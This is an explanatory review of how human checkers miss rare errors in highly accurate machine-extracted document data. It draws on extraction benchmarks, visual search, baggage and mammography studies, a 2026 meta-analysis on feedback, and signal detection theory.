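# The low-prevalence effect in human checking of highly accurate machine-extracted data

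## How machine-extracted data are checked, and how rare the errors are

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have measured it in laboratory search tasks, and it worries people who run airport checkpoints and cancer screening programmes, where nearly every bag or scan is clear. Banks, insurers and public agencies now use software to extract data from documents, and they often ask a person to check the result. If the software gets 98 or 99 items out of 100 right, the errors that person is looking for are also rare.

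There is little direct evidence on whether such checkers miss more wrong values because wrong values are rare, so much of the answer has to come from related tasks. How closely those tasks resemble document checking depends on what checkers do and how rare the errors are.

### From document to database

Suppose someone applies for a loan and uploads a payslip. The lender has already written a schema, which lists the items, or fields, it wants from every payslip, such as employer, employee name, pay date, gross pay, tax withheld, net pay and account number. A model, often a large language model that accepts images as well as text, receives the page and the schema and returns a value for each field, or an empty value if the page doesn't contain that item.

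A checker then sees the payslip on one half of the screen and, on the other, a form containing the machine's answers, called prefilled values. The checker compares each value with the payslip and accepts or corrects it, and the lender's other systems use the result. A passport goes through the same steps but has fewer fields and a more regular layout.

Good software also marks the spot on the page that each value came from, so that the checker doesn't have to search for it, but these marks are often wrong or missing. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents and scored whether each system returned the right value together with the right location. The score, F1, is out of 100 and combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of expected answers the system found. The best system scored 84.9 for naming the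 right page and 46.4 for marking the right words. The general-purpose models and coding agents in the test returned no locations. The checker therefore often has to find the value before comparing it, on a page that may hold several dates or amounts in the same format.

Simple rules can catch some errors before a person checks the data. On an invoice, net amount plus tax plus rounding should equal the gross amount. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) tested one commercial extractor, whose output passed 93 percent of such consistency checks. A rule of this kind catches a misread total but not a due date in the invoice-date field, because a due date is also a valid date. Some organisations also have people check only the fields with the software's lowest confidence scores.

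If a model fills in 40 fields for each of 1,000 documents and gets 99 percent of them right, 400 of the 40,000 prefilled values are wrong. Prevalence, the share of items that contain what the checker is looking for, is then 1 percent. If the checker passes 100 of the 400 wrong values as correct, the miss rate is 25 percent. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, marking a correct value as wrong. If the checker does this with only 1 percent of the 39,600 correct values, the checker raises 396 false alarms while catching 300 errors.

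If machine-extracted data are 99 percent accurate, a checker who accepts all 40,000 values without looking at the source pages has a miss rate of 100 percent, but the checked data are still 99 percent accurate. It is therefore hard to tell this checker from a careful one by the overall accuracy of the data.

### Characters, fields and documents

The 99 percent in that example counts fields. Other people count other things, and the figures are not comparable.

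Character accuracy is the share of individual letters and digits that the software reads correctly. It can be high even when many longer fields contain errors. If a system reads 99 percent of characters correctly and its mistakes fall at random, it gets only about 90 percent of ten-digit account numbers entirely right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). Field-level accuracy is the share of extracted fields that match the source document. Researchers usually require an exact match after minor formatting changes. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a study of invoices, standardised date formats and spacing but counted a misplaced comma or decimal point as an error, because it can seriously disrupt an order. Document accuracy is stricter still, since it is the share of documents in which every field is correct.

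If each of *n* fields is right with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance that a document has at least one wrong field is 1 − *aⁿ*. The table gives the share of documents with at least one error.

| Field-level accuracy | 10 fields | 40 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 98% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

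With 40 fields per document, a system that is 99 percent accurate leaves errors in a third of documents, and one that is 98 percent accurate leaves errors in more than half. Most documents with errors have only one wrong value. At 99 percent accuracy, 33 of every hundred documents contain errors, and 27 of those have exactly one.

Errors are therefore rare per field but common per document, and it isn't obvious which rate matters for the low-prevalence effect. Someone who treats each payslip as a single question ("is this one all right?") meets a problem every third time, while someone who treats the same payslips as 40 separate comparisons each meets a problem once in a hundred comparisons.

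### How accurate the systems are

Accuracy of 98 or 99 percent is hard to find in published measurements. The most useful set is in Goh and Mueller's *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which reports field and document accuracy for five widely used language models from OpenAI and Google on four collections of text. On financial news, with seven fields per text, the models got between 88.7 and 94.9 percent of fields right. On texts containing personal information, with 56 possible fields, they got between 96.6 and 97.9 percent. On tables of data, where some answers required calculation, the range was 82.9 to 96.4 percent. On insurance claims it was 75 to 77.5 percent, but that schema has only four fields, each combining several items, so the score is probably lower than an item-by-item count would give.

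The 97.9 percent is the closest any of them came to the 98 to 99 range, but it may overstate how well the model extracts data. The model was instructed to leave a field empty if the text contained no such item, and few texts can contain close to 56 kinds of personal detail. Leaving a field blank correctly is usually easier than extracting an item that is there.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on real business documents, including scans and handwriting, in June and July 2026. The best, their own product, reached an F1 of 95.6 for correct values, and 96.6 on documents of up to ten pages. The other 13 scored between 47.9 and 93.6. *Invoice Information Extraction* reports that an earlier extractor from the same product family scored 94 percent for fields overall and 91 percent for line items, the rows that list what was bought.

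The only result above 99 percent comes from synthetic documents. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had four models each extract twelve fields from fund offering documents generated by a script, and every model got every field right in every configuration. In a second task, matching the names in a document against a reference list, accuracy was 98.3 percent. Ahuja, an independent researcher working alone, calls the results an upper bound because the documents have no scanning marks, broken tables or inconsistent drafting.

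Accuracy of 98 to 99 percent is believable for short, clean documents in a standard format. For the mixed documents that customers send in, these measurements suggest lower accuracy. None of the measurements comes from a tax authority or a census office, and two of the four teams have an interest in the results. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which makes a tool for flagging untrustworthy outputs, and Zhang and colleagues work on the extractor that scored highest in their own test. An organisation that wants to rely on 99 percent accuracy would have to measure it on its own documents.

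The error rate is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires a correct answer key. Goh and Mueller found major errors in the answer keys of the public benchmarks they examined, so they built new ones. Ahuja discovered late in the study that one key was wrong and that two models had been marked down for correct answers. For most of their real documents, Zhang and colleagues provisionally took a value as true when several systems agreed on it, so a mistake that all the systems made would count as correct. Such errors hardly matter when a model is 80 percent accurate, but a key with 1 percent of its entries wrong has as many mistakes as a model that is 99 percent accurate.

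### Errors come in clumps

The table above is based on the assumption that errors are independent, which can be tested with the personal-information texts. With 56 fields at 97.9 percent accuracy, independent errors would leave about 30 percent of documents entirely correct, but OpenAI's GPT-5 got 46 percent entirely correct. The other four models also got more documents entirely correct than they would have if errors were independent. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, got 26 percent rather than the expected 14 percent.

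More documents are free of errors than the formula predicts, which means that errors cluster in the same documents. Differences in difficulty between fields can't explain this, because if errors were otherwise independent, such differences would make the share of clean documents lower than predicted. By this arithmetic, GPT-5 made about 2.2 errors per faulty document, where independent errors would give 1.7. My guess is that errors cluster because some texts contain many personal details and others almost none, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

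Errors clump little, if at all, in the financial news texts, where the share of fully correct documents is within two percentage points of what would be expected if errors were independent, for all five models.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, nine of the 14 systems scored lower on scanned pages than they did overall. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, fell from 87.1 to 74.2. The other five scored higher on scans, including the open model Qwen3.6, which rose from 87.3 to 92.0. Document length had a larger effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9 on those over fifty, mostly because it dropped whole records from long lists. A dropped record leaves no wrong value in the form to compare with the page, so the checker has to notice that a row on the page is missing from the form.

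*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Spanish invoices in six templates, finds that the difficulty of extraction depends mainly on the template's structure. If the model misreads one supplier's layout, errors will occur whenever that supplier's invoices are processed.

When errors are clumped, fewer documents contain one, even if the average error rate is the same. For example, if nine documents in ten are clean and have an error rate of 0.5 percent per field, and the tenth is a bad scan with a rate of 5.5 percent, the average is still 1 percent. With 40 fields per document, about 18 percent of the clean documents and about 90 percent of the bad scans contain an error. Overall, a quarter of documents do, compared with a third in the table. A checker will soon learn to slow down for the bad scans. But the clean documents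 hold 45 percent of all the wrong values, and errors in them are half as common as the average.

Any particular kind of error is rarer still. Goh and Mueller list several recurring errors, in which the model picks the wrong one of several similar items, such as dates, attaches a value to an unrelated field, or overlooks something. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical error on dense forms was an invented value in a field that should be blank. If 1 percent of fields are wrong and the errors split evenly among five kinds, each kind occurs once in 500 fields. A checker who is good at spotting garbled digits may review many fields before seeing the first invented value.

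### Why banks worry, and what supervisors ask for

Banks have begun to name the human checker as a weak point. In April 2026 the compliance and information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. According to its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 34 percent chose automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to a machine's output instead of judging for themselves. Another 27 percent chose misaligned incentives, and fewer chose a skills gap or unauthorised AI tools. When asked which decision-support tool carried the greatest operational or compliance risk, 28 percent picked document intelligence, which includes data extraction, while 37 percent thought all such tools were equally risky.

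These are opinions collected by a company that sells compliance products to banks, and the survey did not count missed errors. They do show that senior people share the concern. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* links the result to automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system that is usually right, and quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University: "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." At 98 to 99 percent accuracy, extraction errors are at least ten thousand times more common than that, so Hall's remark doesn't apply directly to payslips.

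Regulators give little guidance on how a person should check individual values. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance. It is non-binding, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that reads payslips. It recommends "effective challenge" by experts who examine the model, which is a different job from comparing fields. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. One component covers "human-in-the-loop" controls (OCC, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026)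 notes that higher-risk uses may warrant more substantive human oversight, though the framework creates no new requirements. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Extraction software may be exempt, because the Act's recitals list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and a system that does only this can fall outside the high-risk class.

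## How rarity affects detection in the laboratory, baggage screening and radiology

Most of what psychologists know about rare targets comes from people looking at pictures. In a typical visual search experiment, a volunteer views a series of crowded screens and decides whether each contains a particular kind of object, the target. Experimenters usually put the target on half or all of the screens. This produces plenty of data quickly, but targets are much rarer in airports and screening clinics, where fewer than one bag or scan in a hundred contains one.

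### Tools, guns and road hazards

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared. Twelve observers searched for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent greyscale photographs on a noisy background, which looked a little like X-rays of suitcases. The observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did. The miss rate at 10 percent prevalence fell in between. In a second experiment, the miss rate rose from 11 to 25 to 52 percent as the targets became rarer.

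When tools were rare, the observers missed a larger share of them, gave up sooner on displays without a tool, and raised fewer false alarms.

At 1 percent prevalence, an observer has to judge 2,000 displays to see 20 tools. Each person's miss rate is therefore based on only 20 chances, and a single slip changes it by five percentage points. This is one reason to look for the effect in more than one laboratory task, and many tasks have now shown it. In one test, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. There were 20 weapons, spread over either 40 bags or 1,000. People missed about 20 percent of the weapons in the set of 40 bags and about 40 percent in the set of 1,000. In 2010 Kunar, Rich and Wolfe summarized the research by then as showing that people can miss 30 to 40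 percent of targets that appear on 1 or 2 percent of trials.

The effect also occurs with moving scenes. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. The drivers saw the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each answer. When half of the clips contained hazards, 16 drivers missed 18.2 percent of the hazards. When 4 percent of the clips contained hazards, the same drivers missed 39.7 percent, while their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent.

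Another experiment in that series is closer to document checking, because no organisation would buy an extraction system that is wrong half the time. Thirty-two other drivers saw hazards in either 10 percent or 1 percent of clips, the same change in prevalence that a checker would experience if the software's field-level accuracy improved from 90 to 99 percent. They missed 36.6 percent of the hazards at the higher rate and 56.9 percent at the lower. Each driver's miss rate in the 1 percent session is imprecise because it is based on only five hazards. The researchers also analysed just the first 50 clips of the 10 percent session, which contained about five hazards, and found that drivers missed 30.2 percent of them, so the different number of hazards did not cause the gap.

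### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

Targets that appear once in a thousand displays are very hard to study in a laboratory experiment. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game had 78 kinds of forbidden item, from water bottles to dynamite, and provided data from about 200 million trials. Thirty of the items were ultra-rare, each appearing less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

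Across the item types, detection followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared. Frequency alone accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in detection between items (adjusted R² = 0.92).

The fit is impressive, but the data are observational. The game set the frequencies, and nobody varied them to test whether dynamite would become easy to find if it appeared as often as a water bottle. If the rare items were also harder to recognise, their appearance explains some of the drop in detection. The players also had nothing at stake. The gap between 27 and 92 percent is probably too large for appearance to explain all of it, and APS quotes Mitroff as saying that he replicated the effect several times as the data grew to 1.5 billion trials.

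Mitroff notes that about 0.5 to 1 percent of screening mammograms contain a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. One such sign, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent of cases. Particular kinds of error in documents can also be much rarer than errors overall. In data that are 99 percent accurate, a kind of error that makes up a tenth of all errors occurs once in a thousand fields, which is rare enough to fall in the range where the players missed nearly three quarters of targets. But a bag is more like a page than a field, because it contains many objects. An error that occurs in 0.1 percent of fields occurs on about 4 percent of forty-field pages.

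### Professionals at work

Students and phone-game players may miss targets because they search poorly or don't care. The strongest test of professional searchers is in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms of known status, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's normal breast screening workload under fictitious patient names. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Because the cases were added slowly, the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

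Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study. Half of the cases now had cancer. The researchers could therefore compare how often radiologists missed the same cancers in the two settings:

- In the clinic, they missed 30 percent of the cancers, and they called 20 percent of the healthy cases abnormal.
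- In the laboratory session, they missed 12 percent and called 27 percent of the healthy cases abnormal. Only the difference in misses was statistically significant.

Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The clinic missed 15 of only 50 planted cases, so by a standard calculation its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 44 percent. Only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as one observer.

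The bigger difficulty is that the clinic and the laboratory differ in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic sends a real woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences for a patient. Radiologists who know this have a reason to demand more evidence in the clinic, however common cancer is. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation can't explain the gap between the settings, since the radiologists should have tried harder with what they took for real patients, but trying harder doesn't rule out demanding more evidence. The researchers could not have removed the difficulty, because radiologists in a working clinic would have noticed at once if the cancer rate had risen to 50 percent, or even to 10.

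Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that the 30 percent is within the usual estimate that screening misses 20 to 30 percent of breast cancers, and suggests rarity might account for perhaps half of those misses. He also reports similar effects in cytologists, who examine cells from cervical screening tests under a microscope, and in newly trained airport screeners.

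In the airport study, screeners checked long blocks of bags with few threats and no feedback, separated by a short block with many threats and feedback on every bag. Their miss rate was high at low prevalence even though they received no feedback there. The two kinds of block differed in feedback as well as prevalence, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Whether a screener at a real checkpoint misses a threat depends partly on what they do when in doubt, and rarity reduces detection in the bags they could either pass or reject. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that a screener often takes only about six seconds over an image, with a queue waiting, and may reject a bag because it contains something forbidden or because the objects overlap too much to rule that out. A colleague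 then usually searches the bag by hand.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Some experiments haven't found that people miss rare targets more often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) tested ten radiologists and ten novices on 2,000 lung images each. Half of the images contained one of three abnormalities. Bullae (air pockets that are usually harmless) appeared in 40 percent of the images, ground-glass nodules (which can be early cancer) in 8 percent, and cancers in 2 percent. The radiologists missed 4.3 percent of the bullae, 1.7 percent of the nodules and 1.5 percent of the cancers, the reverse of a low-prevalence effect. The novices missed more of the rarer abnormalities (6.7, 8.7 and 11.5 percent, respectively), but their results varied so much that the difference was not significant.

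Nakashima and colleagues attribute their result to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious and to the task of looking for several kinds of target at once. The first explanation fits the data well, because radiologists often don't mention a single bulla even when they see it. The second is less convincing, because an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group used a similar mixture, with four targets at 34, 10, 5 and 1 percent prevalence. Observers in that experiment detected the rare targets less often, though nobody tested the difference statistically.

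The lung study's easy task and brief displays probably mattered as much. The researchers deliberately made the task easy by using black, grey and white discs as abnormalities, clearly bigger than the blood vessels around them, and the radiologists made almost no errors of any kind. When hardly any images are doubtful, the amount of evidence a person demands makes little difference. Each image also disappeared after at most one second, so the radiologists had no long search to cut short.

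Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' performance in a laboratory, a second result that people often cite as negative. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which captures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases across all possible thresholds for calling a case abnormal. This area can stay the same while the reader misses far more cancers, provided the reader also raises fewer false alarms. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's group reanalysed the same data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, in a way that fits a stricter threshold. The 2003 finding therefore shows that rarity leaves the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue intact, which does not contradict the tool experiment.

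### What 29 publications show together

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of experiments that compared a low prevalence (1 to 30 percent) with a medium one (40 to 60 percent). Roughly 140 comparisons met their criteria, and they could get usable data for 62, from 29 publications. The 2005 tool experiment, the phone game and the planted mammograms are not among the 29, so the meta-analysis adds to that evidence, though several of the same researchers appear in both.

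For each comparison, the researchers calculated the change in two quantities from signal detection theory. The decision threshold is how much evidence people require before they report a target. Sensitivity is how well people can tell targets from other things, regardless of any bias towards answering yes or no. The researchers expressed each change as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

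The threshold for reporting a target shifted by *g* = −1.80 (95 percent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where the minus sign means that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. This is a very large effect for psychology. The average person at low prevalence required more evidence than roughly 96 percent of people did at medium prevalence. Sensitivity barely changed, at *g* = 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), a difference that chance could easily produce.

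The size of the threshold shift varied a lot between studies. Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study would probably find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, so they expect one in nearly any search task, though in some it may be too small to notice. They found no reliable differences between letters, objects, luggage and medical images, or between tasks with and without time limits. They also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so professional checkers can't assume that experience will protect them.

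The direction of the average shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts than bigger ones, as would happen if researchers or journals had left weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are the likelier cause, but this is hard to check because they included only published, peer-reviewed work in English, and the unusable comparisons outnumbered the usable ones. They also argue, soundly, that missing studies could hardly cancel a shift this large. Still, −1.80 is more likely to be too large a shift than too small.

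### Does the effect keep growing as errors get rarer?

Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions, and that the relationship looked roughly linear. If it is linear, going from 10 percent prevalence to 1 percent adds about 0.5 to the shift, and going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds only about 0.05. So if better software raised the accuracy of the data from 99 to 99.9 percent, making errors rarer still, checkers would be hardly worse off.

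Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve, by contrast, implies that a fall in prevalence from 1 percent to 0.1 percent harms detection as much as a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The evidence leans towards the curve, at least near the bottom of the range. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis fell between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent, so there is little data to support the straight line where the two accounts differ most. In the road experiments, drivers used a clearly stricter threshold at 1 percent than at 4 percent, whereas the straight line predicts little difference, though different drivers took part at each rate. The phone game is the only large source of data on rates far below 1 percent. It has the weaknesses of a game, but it is still the best available evidence that people may check less well as the software improves.

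### What feedback does to the effect

In most laboratory experiments, volunteers learn after each answer whether it was right. Few checkers of extracted data get this feedback. If they miss a wrong account number, another department may find it weeks later, or it may never be found.

In the meta-analysis, the threshold shift was 0.97 larger (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies without feedback. When the feedback almost always confirms that there was no target, people quickly learn how rare targets are. Summary feedback after a whole block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

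The finding is statistically fragile. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses and two were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The p-value of 0.034 would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Direct experiments make the finding much more believable. Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated their road experiment with 16 new drivers, this time without telling them after each clip whether they were correct, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Drivers missed 26.6 percent of hazards at 4 percent prevalence and 23.6 percent at 50 percent, a difference well within chance. When drivers got feedback only after missed hazards, the effect returned at about half its size, with 25.6 percent missed at 4 percent prevalence and 16.1 percent at 50 percent. Caruso and colleagues cite similar results from a second hazard study, the identification of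 cancerous blood cells, and a task in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face.

Without feedback, rarity can even make people more willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time and broadened a category as its members became rare. In most of the search tasks, however, the absence of feedback removed people's reluctance to report targets without making them eager to do so.

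### How large an effect document checkers should expect

A threshold shift in standard deviations doesn't show how many targets people miss. For that one has to go back to individual experiments.

| Searchers and targets | Prevalence compared | Missed when common | Missed when rare | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, tools (Wolfe and colleagues) | 50% and 1% | 7% | 30% | +23 |
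| Volunteers, guns and knives (Scientific American) | 50% and 2% | about 20% | about 40% | about +20 |
| Drivers, hazards, feedback on every clip (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% | +21.5 |
| Drivers, hazards, no feedback on each clip (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% | +3 |
| Radiologists, planted cancers (Evans and colleagues) | 50% and about 1% | 12% | 30% | +18 |
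| Novices, easy lung lesions (Nakashima and colleagues) | 40% and 2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | +4.8 |
| Radiologists, easy lung lesions (Nakashima and colleagues) | 40% and 2% | 4.3% | 1.5% | −2.8 |

Four of the seven rows show a rise of about 20 points, even though the tasks were very different. The other three come from an experiment without feedback on each answer and from one whose targets were hard to overlook.

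Document checkers resemble the drivers in the fourth row in the feedback they get, which would suggest a small effect. The main reason to doubt this is the radiologists, who missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic, even though Wolfe describes the feedback that experts get in a clinic or at an airport as partial at best. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect of feedback to what people come to expect, and people can form expectations in other ways. The radiologists knew from years of work that cancer is rare, without anyone marking their answers. A checker whose employer advertises the software as 99 percent accurate also knows that errors are rare. The drivers in the no-feedback experiment heard that hazards would be "relatively rare", but they had no figure and no years of experience to back this up.

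The meta-analysis also gives a rough lower limit for the threshold shift without feedback. Even if all 62 comparisons had included feedback on each answer, subtracting the 0.97 that feedback adds would leave a shift of about −0.8, which is still large. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments that found no effect without feedback, and nobody has yet done so.

The other uncertainty is whether a checker responds to the error rate per field or per document. The rate per field, 1 to 2 percent, is at the bottom of the range researchers have studied most. With 40 fields to a document and 98 percent accuracy, the rate per document falls in the "medium prevalence" range that Caruso and colleagues used for comparison, so a checker who judges whole documents might show no low-prevalence effect. However, Wolfe describes a well-known problem in radiology, that finding one abnormality makes a reader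 less likely to report a second. Extraction errors tend to cluster in the same documents, so a checker who relaxes after correcting one value on a badly read payslip could easily miss the next error.

When 1 to 2 percent of values are wrong, a person checking field by field can reasonably be expected to have a miss rate zero to 20 percentage points higher than if half the values were wrong. This is an estimate, because the effect has not been measured on documents. Feedback on every field would push the increase towards the top of that range.

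## Why rare targets are missed

The range of zero to 20 percentage points is wide partly because rarity can lead people to miss targets in several ways, some of which may not arise when a person checks a payslip. Psychologists have proposed four main causes. People may demand more evidence before reporting a target, stop looking too soon, give the usual answer out of habit, or look straight at the target without recognising it. These causes overlap, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

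### A stricter decision threshold

Suppose a checker compares an account number on the screen with the one on a smudged payslip. The machine may have read a 3 as an 8, or the scan may just be poor. The checker must decide from how wrong the value looks whether to mark it as an error.

Signal detection theory represents the checker's impression of a value as a number, *x*, which tends to be higher for wrong values than for correct ones, though the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the distance between the two peaks is the sensitivity, d′. The checker marks a value as wrong if *x* is above the decision threshold, *c*, which is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A checker with *c* = 0 has no bias toward either answer, and the higher *c* is, the more evidence the checker needs before calling a value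 wrong.

If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*, then:

- miss rate = Φ(*c* − d′/2)
- false alarm rate = Φ(−*c* − d′/2)

Raising the threshold for flagging a value increases misses and reduces false alarms, even though the checker is still just as good at telling wrong values from correct ones.

The best place for the threshold depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on what each mistake costs. An ideal checker marks a value as wrong whenever passing it would cost more, on average, than flagging it. To decide, the checker needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a wrong value would give this impression than a correct one would. The ideal checker says "wrong" when that ratio exceeds

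β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at *x* is e^(d′*x*), so the ideal threshold is *c* = ln(β)/d′.

An ideal checker with d′ = 3, a figure chosen only for illustration, sets β at 1 and *c* at 0 when half the values are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. It misses about 7 percent of the wrong values and raises false alarms on about 7 percent of the correct ones. If only 1 percent of the values are wrong, β rises to 99 and *c* to about 1.5. The checker then misses about 51 percent of the wrong values and raises false alarms on about 0.1 percent of the correct ones.

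In the earlier example, 400 of the 40,000 values are wrong. The ideal checker misses about 205 of these errors and raises about 48 false alarms. A checker who kept the threshold at 0 would miss only 27 errors but raise about 2,650 false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal checker does better despite missing about half of the errors.

Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a false alarm wastes 30 seconds on a second look, and a missed error takes 25 minutes to fix. A miss then wastes 50 times as much time as a false alarm, so β falls to about 2, and the ideal checker misses only about 10 percent of the wrong values but raises about 1,660 false alarms. If a miss wasted 99 times as much time, this would exactly offset the rarity of errors, and the ideal threshold would return to 0.

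Whether a shift in the threshold is a mistake therefore depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that stricter thresholds do harm where misses are catastrophic and help where false alarms are the bigger problem. Misses and false alarms can also affect the organisation and the checker differently. A checker whose employer counts documents per hour loses time to every false alarm and may never hear about the misses. That checker has good reason to set a strict threshold, and it would be odd to call this a failure of attention.

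How much a shift matters also depends on how easy the errors are to see. The formulas give these miss rates for an ideal checker:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Half the values wrong, equal costs | 1% wrong, equal costs | 1% wrong, a miss costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 7% | 51% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6% | 0.9% |

Rarity causes few extra misses when d′ is 5, a plausible value for clear print with the right spot on the page marked, but it could make the check useless on a bad scan, where d′ might be 2. Even a perfectly rational checker can therefore show a large low-prevalence effect on one document and almost none on another.

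People shift their thresholds less than an ideal observer would. Kosovicheva and colleagues showed drivers dashboard-camera clips and gave them feedback on every clip. The drivers' average rates of misses and false alarms imply a d′ of about 2.3 when half of the clips contained hazards and 2.5 when 4 percent did. Their threshold rose from about 0.2 to about 1.0. If misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad, the ideal threshold at 4 percent would have been about 1.3, and an ideal driver would have missed about half of the hazards rather than the 40 percent these drivers missed. These calculations are rough because they use group averages, but they suggest that the drivers were more willing to report a hazard than the rarity of hazards alone would justify.

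The best evidence for a stricter threshold is the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which found a large shift in *c* and almost no change in sensitivity. But *c* is calculated only from people's final answers. A person who gives up halfway through a display finds fewer targets and has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so their answers look much like those of someone with a stricter threshold. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure how long people search and where they look.

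### Stopping too soon

Someone who searches a crowded picture and finds nothing has to decide when to stop. In the 2005 experiment with tools, observers sped up after correct answers and slowed down after mistakes. A hasty "no" was often wrong when tools were common, so the observers took their time. When tools were rare, "no" was nearly always right, and they kept getting faster until they were giving up in less time than it took, on average, to find a tool.

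People do not seem to miss rare targets simply because they rush the usual answer. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put a target in 98 percent of simulated bags. Although "yes" was now the usual answer, people did not give it faster. They became much slower to say "no" on the few bags without a target, and they raised more false alarms.

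Wolfe and Van Wert explain this with two thresholds. The decision threshold is how much evidence a person needs to call an object a target, and the stopping threshold is how long they search before answering "no". When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence and stop sooner. When nearly every bag has a target, they accept weaker evidence and search longer, because they are almost sure that a target is there.

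In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The decision threshold and the time people took to say "no" followed the wave, but sensitivity and the time people took to say "yes" did not.

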